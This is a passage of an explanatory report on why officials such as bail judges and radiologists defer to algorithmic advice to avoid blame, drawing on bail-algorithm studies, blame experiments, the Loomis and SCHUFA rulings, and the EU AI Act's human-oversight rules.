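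The two kinds of mistake had different consequences. If an official called a ball in and Hawk-Eye showed that it was out, the player who challenged normally won the point. If an official wrongly called a ball out, the call stopped play, and the umpire in charge had to decide whether to award the point or replay it. The players could argue about that decision too.

Officials became more likely to call close balls in. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Their overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not get worse. After a public correction, officials also tended not to repeat the same mistake later in the match, especially if they had wrongly called a ball out.

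This shift fits Albright's model, in which people move their threshold when one kind of mistake becomes more unpleasant, and so make more of the other kind. But the officials received no advice before making a call, so they had none to follow or override. They may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, avoid an argument or learn from the corrections, and Almog and colleagues can't separate these motives. The matches with challenges also weren't chosen at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments they could observe both before and after the change, the shift was about 30 percent smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

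### Protection that voters don't give

If voters don't excuse judges who follow algorithms, judges who follow them to protect themselves may be misjudging the public. News reports could encourage this mistake, because an official who ignored a warning, as in Milwaukee, makes a good story. Officials hear about such cases, but rarely about a colleague who ignored a score without consequences or one who cited a score and lost the next election anyway. Professionals don't always misjudge the public, though. The medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment accurately predicted how laypeople would judge a doctor.

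Officials may also be thinking about a minority of voters who could decide a close election. In Ozer and colleagues' second study, the people who trusted experts most did blame a judge more for overriding the algorithm.

Officials may also want protection from people other than voters. Immigration officers don't stand for election, so if they follow a risk tool to protect themselves, it is probably from their superiors. A superior can count how often each officer overrides the tool, even if no one has come to harm. A doctor may fear a jury, and the radiology experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable. Lawyers in Eau Claire had to satisfy the judge. One interviewee said that judges who received a proposed agreement now began by asking whether anyone had done a COMPAS assessment, and that lawyers who had not done one needed a good reason.

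Which decision is safer for a judge can also depend on who the judge answers to. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky, which elects its judges, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints them. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment, and two successive governors supported reform. A judge there who released low-risk defendants was doing what the governor wanted. The two states' reforms also differed in other ways, so the contrast can't show how much the method of selecting judges mattered.

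Expecting even a little protection from AI advice can change a close decision. In the worked example, a defendant with an 11 percent risk is just above the judge's threshold for harsh bail. Lenient bail has an expected loss of 0.11 × 5 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for harsh bail. If the judge thinks a recommendation would reduce the loss from a visible mistake by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.495 and the judge chooses it instead. A judge who was much surer that the defendant was dangerous would need to expect far more protection before choosing lenient bail.

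Researchers could ask judges to predict the blame scores that voters would give in each version of Ozer and colleagues' story. If judges expected following the algorithm to reduce blame a lot, the researchers could tell half of the judges the voters' actual scores and compare the two groups' later decisions. Judges who had followed algorithms to avoid voters' blame should then follow them less often, while those who believed the advice or worried about a different audience should not change their behavior.

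### Asking for advice in the first place

Once officials have a recommendation, they can only follow it or override it. Before that, they may be able to choose whether to get one at all. Getting one is risky because they don't yet know what the advice will be, and if they disagree with it, critics can use the record of it against them.

The invented blame scores from the magistrate's robbery case show how large the risk is. The magistrate's blame was 60 without advice, 50 after following it and 75 after overriding it. Suppose the magistrate asks for advice in every case, and overrides it in some share of the cases that end in harm. The average blame in those cases is:

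(1 − share overridden) × 50 + share overridden × 75

This is below 60 only if the share overridden is less than 40 percent. In general, asking for advice reduces average blame only when the share overridden is smaller than the discount divided by the sum of the discount and the penalty. In the radiology experiment, the discount averaged 4 points and the penalty 15, so the share would have to be below 4 ÷ 19, or about 21 percent. Without a discount, asking for advice can't reduce blame for a given harm, but it could still reduce the number of harmful outcomes, which might matter much more to an official's career.

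An official who always follows recommendations is never penalized for overriding one. Getting advice is therefore a safer way to avoid blame for officials who plan to follow it than for those who plan to use their own judgment.

Private advice avoids some of this risk, because an official can mention it when it helps and keep quiet when it doesn't. Hartmann and Wenzelburger report that when Eau Claire first introduced COMPAS, public defenders could decide whether to share a client's results with the other people involved in a case. A defender could show the prosecutor a low score and say nothing about a high one. This works only until prosecutors learn that defenders usually have a score, because they may then assume that any score they aren't shown is high.

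Once advice becomes normal, people may need an excuse for not asking for it, as the lawyers in Eau Claire did. If observers gave the magistrate 70 points of blame instead of 60 for not consulting an available program, asking for advice would be safer unless the magistrate overrode it in at least 80 percent of the harmful cases. Officials might then ask for advice they don't expect to find useful, just because everyone else asks for it.

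Concern about appearances can also discourage people from using AI. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments by Almog. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations because of how following them would look, even though other people's opinions didn't affect their pay. In the other, workers used AI less when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on it. An official who wants to seem competent may prefer not to be seen taking AI advice, even if it would be a useful excuse later.

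Kentucky offers a rough idea of what officials do when they can choose whether to consider a prediction. Before the law required discussion of risk levels, judges apparently considered them in about 80 percent of cases. Most judges were therefore willing to hear a prediction, although the officer on the telephone may have mentioned it without being asked. Predictions did not yet come with recommendations, so a judge who heard one had no specific advice to override.

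Officials often don't decide whether to adopt the systems that advise them. Legislators imposed the recommendations on Kentucky's judges, and hospital managers decide which programs their radiologists use. After an accident, a manager who bought an AI system can say that the staff had the best available tool, while a radiologist who disagreed with it has to explain why.

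## When does self-protective deference harm decisions, and what rules would change it?

An official who follows an AI's advice only to avoid blame may still make a better decision. If officials are usually wrong when they override the AI, then anything that discourages overriding, including fear of blame, should improve their decisions.

### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who also studied judges before elections, measured how good judges' overrides are in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). The paper covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 54 percent of its recommendations to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release.

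A judge may override an algorithm just because the judge is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which has nothing to do with skill. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

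The researchers couldn't observe how many of those defendants would have gotten into trouble if all had been released, because some were in jail. But which judge a defendant got was almost random, since it depended on who was on shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. For all defendants together, they estimated that 14.7 percent would have gotten into trouble. Lower cutoffs gave the algorithm's estimated results at lower release rates.

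At equal release rates, defendants released by judges got into trouble 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69 percent did worse than if they had picked people at random. The 69 percent figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

Among defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent got into trouble, more than the 14.7 percent expected if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of those they detained would have got into trouble. The estimate is rough, and the detained group could have been somewhat riskier than the released one. The results were similar when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes, as judges might have done if they cared more about violence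 than about missed court dates.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers compared the judges most likely to be in this minority with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts in its formula in much the same way. For each group, the researchers trained a program to predict the judges' decisions from those facts alone. The skilled judges did better than the program that imitated them, while the others did worse than theirs. This suggests that the skilled judges made good use of facts outside the formula and that such facts misled the others.

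Some of those facts were in the report that judges read before deciding. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight to real warning signs, such as a threat to a witness. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

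Part of the skilled judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set on release rather than from better predictions. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and these requirements may have prevented misconduct.

Fear of blame might not have prevented the bad overrides. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, the less skilled judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate did not fall. The less skilled judges became much more likely to override advice to release defendants with low risk scores. If they were afraid of a scandal, the fear led them to make more bad overrides. Self-protection encourages officials to follow an AI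 mainly when the AI is at least as cautious as they are.

### When following the advice does harm

Deference is most harmful when the official knows something important that the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI makes recommendations in 100 cases and gets 15 wrong. An official who didn't fear blame would override eight recommendations, correcting six wrong ones but rejecting two right ones.

| What the official does | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice rejected | Mistakes in 100 cases |
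|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all eight overrides | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Makes none of them | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Makes a random half of them | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Gives up only the two bad ones | 6 | 0 | 9 |

If fear stops all eight overrides, the official loses six corrections and avoids two errors, so the number of mistakes rises from 11 to 15. The increase would be four however often the AI was wrong. Here all mistakes count as equally harmful. If rejecting right advice did more than three times as much harm as following wrong advice, the official would do less harm by making no overrides.

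The result also depends on the official's skill. A second official who corrected two wrong recommendations but rejected six right ones would make 19 mistakes, so following every recommendation out of fear would prevent four. Most judges in the bail study were more like this second official.

The last row of the table suggests that a little fear could be useful if it stopped only the overrides an official was least sure of. An example from McLaughlin and Spiess shows how this could work. A defendant will offend if two numbers add up to 1 or more, and each number is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The judge sees only one number, and the algorithm uses only the other. Suppose that the algorithm recommends detention when its number is above 0.5, and that needless detention does as much harm as a wrongful release.

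A judge who always follows the advice to detain is wrong in 25 percent of those cases. Overriding it whenever the judge's own number is below 0.25 cuts the error rate to 12.5 percent, the lowest the judge can reach. Suppose that fear of blame makes a wrongful release against advice feel three times as bad. The judge then overrides only when the number is below 0.125. This halves the overrides but raises the error rate only to 15.6 percent, because the overrides given up are the ones the judge was least sure of. Giving up the rest as well would add three times as many errors as giving up the first half. However, this judge knows exactly how much the private information is worth, and many of the real bail judges evidently did not.

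Deference also spreads an AI's errors across many cases. When 60 judges decide independently, their mistakes differ, so a defendant whom one would misjudge may come before another who gets it right. If all 60 follow a program that exaggerates the danger posed by homeless people, every homeless defendant faces the same error. In an earlier draft of their paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) cite research by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on a child maltreatment hotline that sometimes showed its staff wrongly calculated risk scores. The staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the right ones. If they had been afraid to override any score, more of the errors would have affected families.

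When officials always defer, nobody learns which overrides would have been right. If judges detain everyone with a high score, no one can see how many of those people would have behaved well, so the program's records can't show whether it is too strict. Angelova and colleagues could test the algorithm only because judges sometimes released defendants it recommended detaining, which gave the researchers outcomes to study.

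### Making it safer to disagree

Many overrides of AI advice are mistakes, so simply encouraging more of them could make decisions worse. A good rule would protect officials who override the advice for a sound reason, and expose to blame those who follow or override it without one.

An agency could show officials a prediction without a recommendation. Albright's work suggests that recommendations change decisions even when the prediction stays the same, so removing them should reduce the pressure on officials to conform. But each official would then have to decide how much risk to accept, and similar defendants might be treated less consistently. Judges would also lose any protection from blame that a lenient recommendation gives them. And people can still treat a very high score as a recommendation, as when a doctor takes it as advice to order a test.

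For this reason, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should also withhold its score when its estimate of the right decision is least certain. The official could then use private knowledge without going against the algorithm. They also show that if officials are afraid to override advice to detain, the algorithm should give that advice less often. Withholding a score does deprive officials of some useful information. If a release ended in a death, an agency might also struggle to explain why it had kept the risk score from the judge.

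Officials could also record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Mock jurors were more lenient with a radiologist who had read the scan first without AI, so this could make overriding less risky. The records would also show agencies which officials improve on the AI's advice. But recording a first judgment takes time, and it can hurt officials who change their minds. If an official first decides to detain someone, then follows advice to release them and the release goes badly, the file will show the original decision to detain. Officials might protect themselves by writing vague first judgments or refusing to revise them. Courts would also have to change their paperwork. In the mid-Atlantic city, the risk score was on the same report as the other facts, and judges usually decided from that report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

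Kentucky required judges to give reasons only for overriding the advice, which made following it less work. Requiring reasons for either choice would remove this difference and make it harder to follow advice without thinking, but it would also create far more paperwork. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases, so they would have had to write reasons about 37,900 times instead of 6,800. Many would probably start copying the same sentence. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whichever way the judge decided, would take less work and might lead to better answers.

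Agencies could also publish the AI's error rates. Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had rejected an AI's warning about a brain bleed when they knew that half of its warnings were false. But a low error rate could have the opposite effect. If a program is right 95 percent of the time, overriding it may look reckless, even to people who agree that the official had good evidence in that case. The published rate may also be wrong for the local population if the developers tested the program elsewhere.

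Finally, superiors could judge how officials reach decisions instead of how the decisions turn out. Reviewers could read a random sample of files without knowing the outcomes, then criticise officials who followed bad advice without thinking and defend those who reasonably overrode advice, whatever the outcome. This would reduce outcome bias, but reviewers might reward officials for writing convincing reasons rather than for making good decisions. For instance, a judge could write a plausible paragraph about why a missing telephone number was worrying.

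Results over many cases are a useful check on this. In the bail study, judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for chance), but the estimates for individual judges were usually too imprecise to show which judges outperformed the algorithm. An agency also can't stop voters or jurors from judging an official by a single disaster.

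### What the law requires

Courts and legislators have mostly tried to make people think for themselves when they use AI, and have done less to protect people who then disagree with it.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a risk assessment that the state's corrections department chose in 2012 for its staff across Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee an officer. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. When refusing probation, the judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

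The court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but must not let it determine the sentence. It also ordered that reports containing a score warn judges of the following:

- The company has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs different factors.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
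- Users must keep checking and updating such tools as populations change.

The court separately cautioned judges that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It also cited guidance from the state corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. Such a figure could protect officials by showing that some overrides are normal, but managers might turn it into a quota.

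After *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a judge who rejects a high COMPAS score can cite the court's own doubts about the tool, but a judge who wants to follow the score can comply with the ruling by listing a few other reasons beside it. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can check that. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeals court would find it hard to tell which a judge had done.

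In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union paid more attention to what people actually do with a score. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made solely by automated means. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court rejected this argument in December 2023. According to the National Law Review, it decided that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court noted that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

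The ruling makes it harder for an AI supplier to avoid responsibility by pointing to the people who follow its advice. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the legal duty falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling may also apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. But the ruling doesn't protect a loan officer who overrides a score. A bank might even ask staff to override a few scores just to appear less reliant on them.

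The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override that output by disregarding or reversing it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much.

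Awareness of automation bias won't prevent self-protective deference, because officials may know the AI is wrong and still follow it when overriding it could end their careers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues more broadly that the Act pays too little attention to how a system's design and the context of its use cause over-reliance. For example, a supplier could provide a well-designed override button, but a manager could discipline staff for using it.

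Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications, such as face matches, before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for policing and border control. A second person may catch a mistake, but each checker also gains someone to share the blame with.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026,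 reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

### Who does human oversight protect?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. The policies can still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. Agencies and suppliers can then blame that human when something goes wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

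The Loomis ruling illustrates Green's concern. The court allowed judges to use a secret formula that nobody had validated for Wisconsin, and trusted them to give it the right weight. The bail study suggests that most judges would weigh it badly.

One reply to Green is that some people provide useful oversight. The best bail judges improved on the algorithm, and the hotline staff noticed wrongly calculated scores. Removing human overseers would not fix the algorithm, and governments might have adopted it even without an oversight rule. A human decision-maker can also listen to a defendant's objections, which has value even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. But these replies don't fully answer Green, who wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. Angelova and colleagues' method could supply some of that evidence,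 but only after judges had used the algorithm for some time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made a related argument in 2019. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The operator protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors more than on how automation had left them unprepared. An official who follows AI advice in the hope of avoiding blame may similarly end up taking the blame for the AI's failure.

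The experiments on advice only partly support Elish. Leib and colleagues' evaluators punished people less for following an AI's selfish advice, and mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had also missed. But when Nguyen and colleagues told jurors that an AI couldn't be at fault, some moved its share of the fault to the person who had used it.

Another objection is that the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. A magistrate with a full case file and an afternoon to read it has a real chance to reject bad advice, whereas the pilots had only minutes to understand what was happening. A judge who must decide during a short telephone call has much less chance than the magistrate, and so does a caseworker whose manager penalises overrides.

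Courts could judge how much control officials really have partly by how often they reject an AI's advice, much as the EU court looked at how often banks refused people with low scores. A low rejection rate wouldn't be enough to show that officials lacked control, because the AI might usually be right. Investigators would also need to check how often officials followed the advice when it was plainly wrong, as the researchers did with the hotline's faulty scores. If officials followed it just as often then, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever had made it so hard for them to refuse.
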